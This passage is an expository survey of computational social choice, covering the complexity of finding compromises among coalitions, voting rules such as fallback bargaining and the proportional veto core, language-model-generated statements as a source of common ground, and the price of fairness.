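In Euclidean space, compromises between two coalitions always lead to a most-supported proposal, but someone still has to find each compromise. In *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, Elkind and colleagues study how hard this is for a computer that knows every agent's ideal point. The difficulty of the three tasks they consider depends on whether the group can propose any point in space or only bundles of yes-or-no clauses.

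| What the computer has to find | Any point in space | Yes-or-no clauses |
|---|---|---|
| a proposal that all agents approve | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| a proposal that at least a given number of agents approve | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| the next compromise between existing coalitions | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP |

### Approval by everyone

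Put the status quo at the origin. In Euclidean space, an agent with ideal point v then approves a proposal p exactly when

|p|² < 2 v·p.

Here |p| is the distance from p to the status quo, and v·p is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. If v·p is negative or zero, the agent rejects p. If it is positive, she may still reject p for going too far, but she will accept it once it is shrunk enough, because halving p halves the right-hand side and divides the left-hand side by four.

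Finding a proposal that everyone approves therefore only requires finding a direction x whose inner product with every ideal point is positive. This gives one linear inequality per agent, so the problem is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the housing cooperative, x = (1, 1, 1) has an inner product of 9 with each household's ideal point. Everyone then approves the proposal (t, t, t) if 3t² < 18t, that is, for any positive t below 6, so (3, 3, 3) works and (6, 6, 6) just fails.

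When proposals are texts made up of clauses, approval is also a linear inequality, because the text must contain more clauses an agent wants than clauses she doesn't. But a text can't contain part of a clause, and linear programming doesn't guarantee a whole-number solution.

Elkind and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating into it the problem of finding a group of a given size in which no two people know each other. Their translation uses pairs of agents who both want a certain clause A and disagree about every other clause. Each agent approves a text only if it contains more clauses they want than clauses they don't. Adding the two agents' requirements cancels everything except A, so any text they both approve must contain A, along with equally many of the other clauses from each agent's list.

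Two of the five agents who needed a 3-compromise form such a pair. One wants clauses 1 and 2, the other wants clauses 1 and 3, and the only texts both approve are clause 1 alone and all three clauses together. With enough pairs like this, the translation can force some clauses into the text and tie others together. Further agents rule out groups that are too small or that include two people who know each other, so a text that satisfies all the agents exists exactly when there is a large enough group of strangers.

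### As much support as possible

When no proposal can satisfy everyone, the group may want the one with the highest support. In Euclidean space, the highest possible support depends only on the directions of the agents' ideal points from the status quo. Each agent can be marked on a sphere around the status quo, in the direction of her ideal point. A proposal can win only the agents marked in the hemisphere centred on its own direction, excluding the edge, and it wins all of them if it is close enough to the status quo. The highest possible support is therefore the largest number of marks that fit into one such hemisphere.

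Johnson and Preparata (1978), in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, proved that finding this hemisphere is NP-complete if the number of dimensions can grow. The problem came from political science, where J. B. Kadane and R. Friedheim sought a position on several issues that a majority of voters would likely support. Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey (1991), in *Recognizing majority-rule equilibrium in spatial voting games*, worked out the link to voting, including the step of shrinking the proposal. Elkind and colleagues cite neither paper and give their own proof.

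The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a group of agents. The space has two coordinates for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". For each variable, a large bloc of agents approves a proposal only if the two coordinates add up to less than zero, so they cannot both be positive. One smaller bloc wants the "true" coordinate to be positive and another wants the "false" coordinate to be positive. A proposal that the large bloc approves can satisfy at most one of these smaller blocs, which amounts to choosing a value for the variable. Each condition in the formula also has one agent, who rejects any proposal whose choices violate it. A formula with 3 variables and 5 conditions becomes a group of 152 agents, and the formula can be satisfied exactly when some proposal has the support of at least 134 of them.

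Winning half of the agents who want some change is easy, though. If a direction is not at right angles to any of their ideal points, each ideal point has a positive inner product with either that direction or its opposite. A short proposal one way or the other therefore wins at least half of these agents, which is a majority if their number is odd. The search becomes hard when the group requires more than a simple majority, or when many members are content with the status quo. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any proposal can beat the status quo in a majority vote is NP-complete. Their proof adds voters whose ideal point is the status quo, so a proposal needs more than a simple majority of the other voters to win a majority of the whole group.

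Approximating the maximum can also be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Densest Region Detection*, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon studied the more general task of finding a region of a given type that contains as many points as possible. They showed that getting within certain constant factors of the best region is NP-hard, with factors that depend on the type of region.

When proposals are made of clauses, there may be no text that half the agents approve. For example, if 100 agents each want a different single clause, no text has more than one approver.

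Someone who finds a proposal with 80 supporters can prove it by showing the proposal to the group, but proving that no such proposal exists is harder. Bartholdi and colleagues explain that, unless NP equals co-NP, there is in general no short proof that no majority can defeat a given point. Their procedure for finding a candidate takes little longer than reading the data. It produces a point that no majority can defeat, if any such point exists, but it is hard to check whether the point it produces meets that condition.

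### Small groups and short agendas

NP-completeness concerns groups of every size with any number of issues. If either number is small, a computer can find the most-supported proposal.

| Proposals | What is small | Running time, up to constant factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| any point | number of agents, n | 2ⁿ linear programs | 20 agents: about a million programs |
| any point | number of dimensions, d | n^(d−1) × log n steps | 100 agents, 3 dimensions: about 66,000 steps |
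| clauses | number of clauses, d | 2^d × d × n steps | 100 agents, 20 clauses: about 2 billion steps |
| clauses | number of agents, n | polynomial in 2^(n × 2ⁿ) and log d | practical guarantee only for a handful of agents |

The method for few dimensions comes from Johnson and Preparata. In the plane, it rotates a line around the status quo and counts the agents on one side. The count changes only when the line passes an ideal point, so the method can sort the agents by angle and go through them once. For the six agents in the plane, it finds a line with the five who approve (−1, 2) on one side. In more dimensions, the method picks one agent at a time and considers only directions at right angles to her ideal point, which leaves a problem with one fewer dimension.

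Johnson and Preparata recommend this method for about four dimensions or fewer. With 100 agents and ten dimensions, it would take about 200 years at a billion steps per second. Elkind and colleagues' method for few dimensions is slower still, since its running time is polynomial in n^(d+1). They could not find a method in which the power of n doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

When there are few agents and many clauses, two clauses are interchangeable if exactly the same agents want them. Three agents divide the clauses into at most eight types, however many clauses there are, and only the number of clauses of each type in the text matters. For each set of agents that might approve the text, the computer has to find whole numbers of clauses of each type that satisfy a list of inequalities. The guaranteed running time grows very quickly with the number of agents n, since 2^(n × 2ⁿ)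 is already 2¹⁶⁰ for five agents.

### Finding the next compromise

A group in the coalition-formation process only has to find its next move, not the best proposal all at once. But with clauses, a fast method for finding that move would also solve the problem of pleasing everyone.

Suppose a mediator has such a method and wants to know whether any text satisfies all n agents. She first runs it on agents 1 and 2, each alone with her ideal text. A compromise must produce a coalition larger than either of the old ones, so the method finds one exactly when there is a text both agents approve. She then puts the two in a coalition around that text and adds agent 3, alone with her ideal text. The next coalition must have more than two members, so it contains all three. The mediator continues adding one agent at a time. After at most n − 1 runs, she has either a text that everyone approves or a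 set of agents that no text can satisfy.

Every step of this argument involves only two coalitions, one of which is a single newcomer, so keeping the number of coalitions small does not make the search easy.

The argument does not work in Euclidean space, where pleasing everyone is easy. Most moves are also easy to find there. When there are at least three coalitions, either two of them can merge or one agent can join a largest coalition, and linear programs can find such a move. These moves never shrink the largest coalition. With n agents, it can grow fewer than n times, with fewer than n merges between consecutive increases. A group that always prefers these moves therefore finds a most-supported proposal in at most n² + 1 moves, or 10,001 for 100 agents.

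Computing a compromise becomes hard near the end of the process, when only two coalitions remain and the next move may have to attract some members of each while leaving others behind. An algorithm that always found such a move quickly could be used to run the whole sequence and quickly find the most-supported proposal. Finding that proposal is NP-complete, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP (the full version of Elkind and colleagues' paper misprints this condition as "unless P ≠ NP"). By this stage the larger coalition already contains at least half the agents, so an odd-sized group that only wants a simple majority can stop before the hard computation begins.

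### Why the moves must run out

If agents make compromises in any order they like, the process can take much longer. *United for Change* shows only that the process ends after at most nⁿ moves, which is 10²⁰⁰ for 100 agents. Elkind and colleagues lower the limit to 2ⁿ moves for compromises between two coalitions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 agents.

Their proof gives each coalition of s members a value of 2ˢ − 1 and adds up the values. Suppose two coalitions, each with at most b members, form a new one with at least b + 1. The new coalition is worth at least 2^(b+1) − 1, which is 1 more than the combined value of two coalitions of b members. Any members left behind add to the total, so every compromise raises it by at least 1. The total starts at n or more and can never exceed 2ⁿ − 1.

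This total rises even when the sum of squared sizes falls. For example, when two coalitions of five members become one of six and two of two, the total rises from 62 to 69. For compromises among up to k coalitions, a similar argument gives a limit of kⁿ.

### A very slow route to agreement

The limit of 2ⁿ might be far higher than necessary, so Elkind and colleagues also look for groups that actually take a long time. Their Euclidean example is a larger version of the housing cooperative, with as many dimensions as agents. Each agent's ideal point lies on a separate axis, at distance 1 from the status quo.

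In this space, every set of agents has a proposal that exactly those agents approve. For a set of s agents, the proposal is the point with 1/s on each of their axes and 0 on the others. Its squared distance is 1 − 1/s from each member and 1 + 1/s from each non-member, while the status quo is at distance 1 from everyone. In the cooperative, where the unit is nine hours, the proposal is (4.5, 4.5, 0) for Ana and Ben and (3, 3, 3) for all three.

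Something similar is possible with clauses. Suppose there are n agents and 2n clauses. Nobody wants any of the first n, and each agent wants all but one of the last n, with each agent rejecting a different one. For any set of s < n agents, a text can combine the n − s clauses they all want with n − s − 1 clauses that nobody wants. Members of the set want just over half of the clauses in this text, and everyone else wants just under half.

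Since any set of agents can have its own proposal, two coalitions can choose which members to leave behind when they form a new one. In the slow sequence, all agents start alone, and each move takes two coalitions of equal size a and forms a new one with a + 1 members. The other a − 1 agents stay in the two old coalitions, divided as evenly as possible. Each move adds only about 2^(a/2) to the total value, but the total must reach about 2^√n before any coalition can have more than √n members. Elkind and colleagues conclude that the number of moves can be of the order of 2^(√n/2), which is 32 for 100 agents and 1,024 for 400. The constants in their proof lower the guaranteed numbers to about 17 and 682.

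Counting the moves directly gives much larger numbers. A coalition of two takes one move. A coalition of three requires two coalitions of two and one more move, for a total of three moves, and a coalition of four takes seven. From coalitions of five onward, the coalitions left behind save work later, so we should subtract the moves needed to build them. A coalition of five requires two coalitions of four and one more move, for a total of 15, but it leaves behind a coalition of two, so the net total is 14.

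| Members of the coalition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 27 | 51 | 357 | 5,311 |

With 100 agents, the sequence can continue at least until some coalition has 14 members. Until then, at least two coalitions must be the same size, because one coalition of each size from 1 to 13 would include only 91 agents. The agents can therefore make more than 5,000 compromises before any coalition has 14 members. For 400 agents, the same calculation gives about 85 million compromises, compared with at most 160,001 in the well-ordered sequence.

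A sensible group would not behave like this. Two coalitions of five that form one of six could instead have united all ten members, since everyone approves the right proposal. If every deal in this example united as many agents as possible, 100 agents would form a single coalition after 99 moves.

Elkind and colleagues' 2022 paper leaves open whether such *best responses* always make the process fast. It also leaves open whether the process can still be very slow if the number of dimensions stays fixed while the group grows. The Euclidean example doesn't settle this, because every additional agent adds a dimension. A third open question concerns groups that choose from an explicit list of proposals. They can find the most-supported proposal by counting approvals, but it is unclear whether the number of moves is polynomial in the length of the list.

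### What depends on P and NP

The bounds on the number of moves hold whether or not P equals NP. Only the conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists assumes that P differs from NP, a question that was still open in December 2026. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime from a human or a machine. He adds that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, in which case groups looking for compromises would be no better off.

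OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis leaves these hardness results intact but removes the support for a stronger claim. The translation from 3-SAT turns a formula with m variables into a space with 2m dimensions. If the hypothesis had been true, any algorithm for finding the most-supported proposal that was polynomial in the number of agents would have needed time exponential in the number of dimensions. That lower bound may still hold, but this argument no longer establishes it.

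The refutation also doesn't provide a faster way to find compromises. OpenAI's algorithm solves formulas with n variables in time of about 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to constants in the exponent. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity), subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require a much larger improvement. Drafting problems also gain variables when translated into 3-SAT, because an agent's approval depends on all the clauses in a text, while each condition in 3-SAT involves only three variables. With 100 agents and 50 clauses, the translation would add thousands of variables, and trying all 2⁵⁰ texts would be faster.

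The algorithm has no practical advantage even on formulas that are already in the right form. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method already used to solve such formulas.

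## What conditions should a good compromise meet?

Suppose three agents all want 10 on a line where the status quo is 0. Each approves everything strictly between 0 and 20, so proposals of 0.1 and 10 both have full support. The coalition-formation process counts as successful if all three form a coalition around 0.1, even though they would all prefer 10. Their preference has no effect because agents in *United for Change* do not compare the proposals they approve by distance.

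### Why small changes are popular

In Euclidean space, an agent who approves a proposal also approves every point between it and the status quo. So moving a proposal towards the status quo never loses an approver and may gain some. Along any straight line from the status quo, support is highest right next to it.

For almost any direction, a short enough step either that way or the opposite way also wins the approval of at least half the agents who want some change. For the six agents in the plane, a step of 0.1 to the right wins agents 3, 4 and 6, and a step of 0.1 to the left wins agents 1, 2 and 5. If a seventh agent joined them anywhere off the vertical line through the status quo, a short enough step either left or right would win a majority. So majority approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good.

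When texts consist of yes-or-no clauses, there may be no text that half the agents approve, and moving a text towards the status quo can lose an agent's approval. For example, an agent who wants only clauses 1 and 2 approves a text with all three clauses. Removing clause 1 brings the text closer to the status quo, but she no longer approves it.

### Maximum support and the standard conditions

By definition, a successful proposal improves on the status quo for every agent who supports it, but it can leave the other agents worse off. Suppose the status quo is 0, six agents want 1, and four want −10. A proposal of 1.9 has six supporters, the most any proposal can have. Each supporter gains 0.1, and each of the other four loses 1.9.

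Counting approvals treats agents equally in the narrow sense that the count stays the same if two agents swap preferences. It ignores how much anyone gains or loses. It also treats proposals equally in a narrow sense, since the same test applies to every proposal except the status quo, although the proposals closest to the status quo pass it most easily. When several proposals tie for the highest support, the outcome depends on who suggests what and on the order of the moves.

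Pareto efficiency, which Nash also required of a fair bargain, rules out 0.1 in the example with three agents, because 10 is better for all of them. A group can choose an efficient proposal without losing any support, because if everybody finds q at least as good as p, everyone who approves p also approves q. In Euclidean space, the efficient proposals are the points in the smallest convex region that contains all the ideal points, since for any point outside the region, the nearest point inside is closer to every agent's ideal point. For the housing cooperative, this region is the triangle of rules with nine hours of work in total. All three households approve one hour of each kind of work, but that point lies outside the triangle, and all three prefer (3, 3, 3).

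Efficiency is a fragile safeguard, though. If a fourth agent who is content with 0 joins the three who want 10, the region runs from 0 to 10, and 0.1 is efficient because any larger change would hurt the fourth agent.

### Asking for more than a majority

If half the group is so easy to win over, one response is to require more than half. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, derive such rules from conditions that a new community might accept before it has any way of voting. If it must not matter who approves a proposal, and extra approvals must never hurt it, then a proposal passes when its approvals exceed some threshold. If two proposals that no agent could approve together must never both pass, the threshold has to be at least half the group, because otherwise each half could pass its own proposal. Abramowitz and colleagues then choose the lowest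 remaining threshold, so the community starts with a simple majority.

The community can later use the rule to change the rule. For such changes they add *posterior consistency*, which requires an amendment to have enough votes under the new rule as well as the old one. Suppose 40 agents out of 100 accept a simple majority and 60 want to require more than 75%. The 60 have enough votes under the old rule but not the new one, so the amendment fails. They can raise the threshold to "more than 59%", which their own 60 votes satisfy, but no further. The 40 can't lower it again, since that would now take 60 votes.

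*How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021), by the same three authors, explains why the threshold for changing the rule should depend on the rule in force. If changing the rule takes fewer votes than passing a proposal, a frustrated majority will change the rule first, as happened with the "nuclear option" in the US Senate. But if a constitution is too hard to change, people may reject it altogether.

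According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), supermajority requirements are meant to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and keep it from cycling. In the cooperative, Ana and Ben could overturn (3, 3, 3) with two votes out of three, but not if a change needed more than two thirds of the votes.

However, a higher voting threshold doesn't prevent tiny changes to the status quo, and may encourage them. Suppose five agents want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the status quo is 0. If a proposal needs three votes, the group can adopt anything between 0 and 12. If it needs four votes, the range shrinks to between 0 and 8, and if it needs all five, to between 0 and 4.

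### Falling back from first choices

Other conditions use the agents' rankings of the proposals, not only their approvals. In *Fallback bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001), all agents start with their first choices. If they don't agree, each adds her second choice, then her third, and so on at the same pace, until some proposal is on everyone's list. The outcome is a proposal whose lowest position in any agent's ranking is as high as possible.

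Suppose 51 agents rank three proposals a, b, c, and the other 49 rank them c, b, a. After one step the agents disagree, and after two steps b is on every list. Brams and Kilgour point out that the outcome may differ if the group requires less than unanimity. In the *majoritarian compromise*, which Murat Sertel and Bilge Yilmaz studied in 1999, the agents stop as soon as some proposal is on the lists of a majority. In this example they stop after one step and choose a, which hardly seems a compromise because the majority gets its first choice and the minority gets its last.

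Fallback bargaining has the opposite weakness. Adding an agent with the same ranking as an existing agent never changes the outcome, as *A Characterization of the Maxmin Rule in the Context of Voting* makes explicit. If 99 agents ranked the proposals a, b, c and one ranked them c, b, a, the outcome would still be b.

Olivier Cailloux, Beatrice Napolitano and Remzi Sanver propose *equal loss* as a principle for compromise, meaning that agents should give up about the same amount. One way to measure an agent's loss is to count how many places the outcome is below its first choice. Everyone loses one place with b, while with a some lose nothing and others lose two. The principle makes sense only among efficient proposals, because if all agents rank the same proposal last, they all lose equally by adopting it.

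When there are infinitely many proposals, positions in a ranking no longer mean anything. For two agents, Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, instead use the share of all possible proposals that an agent finds no better than a given one. Their compromise is the proposal that makes the smaller of the two agents' shares as large as possible. In one of their examples, proposals run from 0 to 1, and the agents' ideal points are 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent dislikes a move to the left of her ideal point twice as much as an equal move to the right. At 0.3, midway between the ideal points, the first agent's share is 70% and the second's is only 40%, because she prefers everything between 0.3 and 0.9 to it. The compromise is 0.375, where both shares are 62.5%.

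The compromise is efficient and both agents have the same share, which is at least half, unless the compromise is a local favourite of one of them. Echenique and Núñez also give a procedure for reaching it. The first agent offers a set of policies, and the second either picks one or answers with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick. A small, selfish first offer allows an equally selfish answer, so the first agent does better by making a generous offer.

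The result depends on how we measure "a share of all policies". Echenique and Núñez prove that with a suitable measure, any efficient policy that gives neither agent her favourite can become the compromise. Rankings of a finite list have a similar problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each rank their own draft first, a mixed draft second and the other's draft last. Fallback bargaining selects the mixed draft. Now Ana submits two slightly reworded copies of her draft and ranks all three versions above the mixed draft. Ben ranks his own draft first, the mixed draft second, Ana's original third and the copies last. Ana's original is now the only proposal in both agents' top three, so fallback bargaining selects it.

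### A veto in proportion to size

Hervé Moulin introduced the *proportional veto core* in 1981. It gives every group of agents the power to block proposals, with more power for larger groups. A group with 30% of the agents can block a proposal if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 70% of the proposals on the list. For a group with 60% of the agents, the threshold is 40%. The core consists of the proposals that no group can block, and Moulin proved that every finite list has at least one.

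In the example with 51 agents against 49, the minority can block a because it prefers both b and c to a. Those are two thirds of the proposals, and the minority needs to prefer more than 51% of them. The majority can block c in the same way. Nobody can block b, because each side prefers only one other proposal to it. If the minority shrinks below a third of the agents, it can no longer block a, and the majority can block b.

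| Rule | 51 agents against 49 | 99 agents against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian compromise | a | a |
| Fallback bargaining | b | b |
| Equal loss among efficient proposals | b | b |
| Proportional veto core | b | a |

The veto core also rules out any proposal if everyone prefers the same alternative on the list, since the whole group can block a proposal with just one better alternative. But the core, like the other rules in the table, gives the status quo no special role. Suppose the 51 agents prefer a to the status quo and the 49 prefer c to it, but all 100 prefer the status quo to b. The core still selects b, which the group would be foolish to adopt. If we add the status quo to the list as a fourth option, the core selects it, while maximum support selects a, with 51 approvals. The group then has to decide whether it wants the most popular change or wants to avoid any change that a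 large minority strongly opposes.

### Common ground among unlimited statements

No list can include every possible text. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore replace the list with a source of random statements, such as a language model that answers a fixed prompt. Instead of counting alternatives, they measure a set S of statements by the probability μ(S) that the source produces one of them. A group T out of n agents can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in S to it and

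μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The tolerance ε, a small number, makes blocking harder. Without it, the core can be empty. For example, if the statements are 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and everybody prefers higher numbers, any statement can be blocked in favor of a higher one. The *critical ε* of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it, so lower values mean better common ground.

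This measure distinguishes between the proposals introduced at the beginning of the section. Suppose the source draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 20. The three agents who want 10 prefer every number between 0.1 and 19.9 to 0.1, so 0.1 has a critical ε of 0.99. The critical ε is 0.01 for 9.9 and zero for 10.

To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements from the source and pick an agent at random, who strikes out the one she likes least. They repeat this with another random agent until one statement remains. No group of the picked agents can block this survivor within the sample. Each member of a group of t agents struck out a different statement that she liked less than the survivor. The set of statements that the whole group prefers to the survivor therefore excludes those t statements and the survivor itself, which makes it too small for the group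 to block the survivor.

Suppose the source produces a, b and c equally often for the 51 and 49 agents above. If Chooi and colleagues drew one copy of each, two agents would each strike one. There is about a 26% chance that both would come from the majority, in which case a would survive. With 300 draws, there are about 100 copies of each statement and 299 strikes. The majority makes about 152 of these, enough to remove every c, and the minority makes about 147, enough to remove every a. The remaining strikes fall on b and leave one copy.

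The number of draws the method needs depends on the tolerance ε and the permitted risk of failure, but not on the size of the population, and it grows roughly with 1/ε². For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions to agents. An agent may have to find her least favourite among thousands of statements. If she compares them two at a time, the whole procedure takes about 58 million comparisons, so a group would need to simulate its members' answers to get guarantees this strong.

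Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose there are two statements, each preferred by half the agents. If the source produces one statement with a probability slightly above 0.5 + ε, the agents who prefer it can block the other. A method therefore has to find out which statement the source favours, which is like detecting a bias of ε in a coin. The typical error in an observed share after n tosses is about 0.5/√n, so with a bias of one percentage point it takes 2,500 tosses to bring the error down to the size of the bias. A similar argument applies to the number of agents the method has to ask.

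Producing a good statement is much easier than recognising one. The core always has a probability of at least ε. To prove this, Chooi and colleagues let each of the n agents in turn strike out statements with a total probability of (1 − ε)/n, starting with those she likes least. The remaining statements have a total probability of at least ε, and all of them are in the core. If the tolerance ε is 0.1, thirty draws therefore have a more than 95% chance of including a statement from the core. In the example with two statements, a handful of draws will almost certainly include both, but the group can't yet tell which one is common ground.

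### How voting rules do on simulated opinions

Chooi and colleagues also tested voting rules on political statements. For each of six topics, a language model wrote 100 statements from the perspectives of 100 fictional people and then ranked them as each person would. Each rule chose from only 20 of the statements, using the rankings of only 20 of the people. Chooi and colleagues then calculated the critical ε of the chosen statement for all 100 people and all 100 statements. They did this 40 times per topic.

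They found the core in these tests using *veto by consumption*, in which all agents wear down their least favourite statements at the same time and speed. The Borda count gives a statement one point each time an agent ranks another statement below it. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first places, and plurality counts only first places. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs. The table gives the average critical ε for the three most polarising topics.

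| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

A critical ε of 0.0865 could mean, for example, that 30% of the agents all prefer nearly 79% of the statements to the chosen one. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. Veto by consumption came first, as expected, since Chooi and colleagues judged the rules by the condition it aims to meet. It is encouraging that 20 agents and 20 statements were enough, because the theory would have required far more. The differences are small except on abortion, because on most topics even a random statement is close to the core. The standard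 voting rules ranked in the same order on real preference data from the PrefLib collection, again with Borda best and plurality worst.

Language models that wrote a new statement did well on the mixed population. On abortion, a model given the 20 statements and everybody's rankings scored 0.0030, where lower is better. When all the fictional people were conservatives, the same method averaged 0.1980, worse than a random choice at 0.1751, while veto by consumption stayed low at 0.0013. Descriptions of the 20 people helped the model more than their rankings did, but it still scored 0.1065. Chooi and colleagues had expected the models to do worse with a one-sided group, because their training aligns them to the general population.

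### Should repeated statements count?

The dispute over the Schulze method matters because the Habermas machine uses it to choose among group statements written by a language model. The method always selects a statement that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, so it selects a when 51 agents prefer it and 49 do not. Chooi and colleagues object that a rule for finding common ground should not let a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas machine, found that minority opinions influence its statements, but this is an average over their experiments and does not guarantee that any particular minority will have influence.

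Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it is *clone-proof*, meaning that adding duplicates of a statement does not change which opinion wins. Ana's copies show why this matters. They also cause problems for the veto core if we count each copy as a separate draft. Ana is half the group, and three of the five drafts are hers. She prefers those three fifths of the list to the mixed draft, so she can block it.

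Chooi and colleagues reply with a case in which repetition should count. A language model produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. Everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. The Schulze method selects the insulting summary no matter how many neutral ones there are. Under the veto core, the minority can block that summary because it prefers the other 99%. They add that clone-proofness is brittle because it covers only statements that every agent treats as duplicates, so near-duplicates can still change the Schulze winner.

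However, how well the veto core protects a minority depends on the source of the statements. If the model in the example had produced 99 insults and one neutral summary, the slight majority could have blocked the neutral summary, and the minority could not have blocked the insults. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source has to be broadly acceptable to the agents, and in their experiments they tie it to the population by drawing a random person and writing a statement from that person's perspective. This also defeats Ana's trick, because submitting more copies doesn't raise her chance of being drawn. Clone-proofness matters more where anybody can flood the list and nobody controls the source. The case for the veto core seems stronger in a group that trusts its source, because its protection for a minority doesn't depend on winning a majority vote.

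A group may also want a second choice in case its compromise proves impractical. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto core to complete rankings of a finite list of proposals. The first-place proposal must be in the ordinary core, and groups have less blocking power over each lower place. For the 51 and 49 agents, b must come first. The majority still has just enough power to keep c out of second place, but the minority can't keep a out, so the ranking must be b, a, c. If b fails, the group falls back on a, the majority's favourite. Reversing the order in which veto by consumption eliminates proposals gives a ranking that meets the condition for rankings.

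## What does a fairer compromise cost in total benefit?

Rankings can show that a compromise protects a minority, but not how much benefit the rest of the group loses as a result. Suppose three agents have ideal points 1, 10 and 10 on a line, and the status quo is 0. An agent's benefit is how much closer a proposal is to her ideal point than the status quo is. The *total benefit* is the sum of the three agents' benefits.

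Every proposal between 0 and 2 has full support. For each unit the proposal moves from 1 towards 10, the agent at 1 loses one unit of benefit and each agent at 10 gains one.

| What the group maximises | Proposal | Benefit of the agent at 1 | Benefit of each agent at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benefit of the worst-off agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| product of the benefits (Nash) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 |
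| total, with full support | just under 2 | just above 0 | just under 2 | just under 4 |
| total | 10 | −8 | 10 | 12 |

At point 1, one agent gets everything she wants, while the other two get a tenth of the way to their ideal point. Maximizing the Nash product instead lowers her benefit by a third of a unit and raises each of the others' by the same amount. Raising the total benefit to almost 4 leaves her with almost nothing, and at point 10 she loses eight times the most she could have gained.

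Most of the loss in total benefit comes from requiring full support, which limits the total to 4 instead of 12. The share lost can be arbitrarily close to 100%. If the agent at 1 wanted 0.1 instead, no proposal with full support could reach a total of 0.4, while 10 would still give a total of 10.2. The loss disappears if the benefits are money and the agents can pay each other. They could then adopt 10 and have the two agents who want it each pay the third agent 6, which would give all three a net benefit of 4.

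Adding up benefits also assumes that a unit of distance is worth the same to every agent. Suppose that reaching her ideal point is worth 1 to each agent, so a unit is worth only 0.1 to the agents at 10. The largest total is then 1.2, at proposal 1, and proposal 10 has a total of −6. The Nash product is still largest at 4/3, because rescaling one agent's benefits doesn't change which proposal maximizes it.

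### The price of fairness

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the price of a fair solution as the share of the largest possible total benefit that the group gives up by choosing it. In air traffic, one of the paper's examples, researchers know how to make schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most of these proposals remain unused, apparently because some airlines would be worse off than they are now.

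Bertsimas and colleagues study two kinds of fairness. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the benefits. *Max-min fairness* first divides each agent's benefit by the most she could get, then makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. If all n agents have the same maximum benefit, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

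1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Agents | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Ordinary problems can reach these worst cases. For example, one user sends data through two cables in a row, each with a capacity of one unit, and each cable also has one user of its own. The total is largest, at 2, if the long-distance user gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives everyone half a unit, for a total of 1.5, so the price of fairness is 25%. Proportional fairness gives the long-distance user a third of a unit and the others two thirds each, for a price of about 17%. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that their bound for proportional fairness is exact when n is a square number, such as 4 or 9. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact bounds for every n.

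The bounds apply only if nobody ends up with a negative benefit and the set of possible benefits is *convex*, meaning that the group can achieve any mixture of two possible outcomes, for instance by drawing lots. Without mixtures, fairness can reduce the total benefit by nearly 100%, even for two agents. Suppose one of them can have everything, worth 1, or they can split it and get 0.01 each. Under both kinds of fairness they must split it, which loses 98% of the total. If they can instead toss a coin for everything, each expects 0.5 and no total benefit is lost. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a group that votes on whole clauses and never draws lots.

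For the agents at 1, 10 and 10, proposals between 0 and 2 give nobody a negative benefit. Within that range, the largest total benefit is 4, and the agents' maximum benefits are 1, 2 and 2. Max-min fairness and proportional fairness both select 4/3, which gives each agent two thirds of her maximum and reduces the total by a sixth, or about 17%. The formulas for unequal maximum benefits allow a loss of up to 46% for proportional fairness and 37.5% for max-min fairness. These losses don't include the drop in the largest possible total from 12 to 4, which occurs because the theorem excludes proposals that make somebody worse off.

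### When the group knows only rankings

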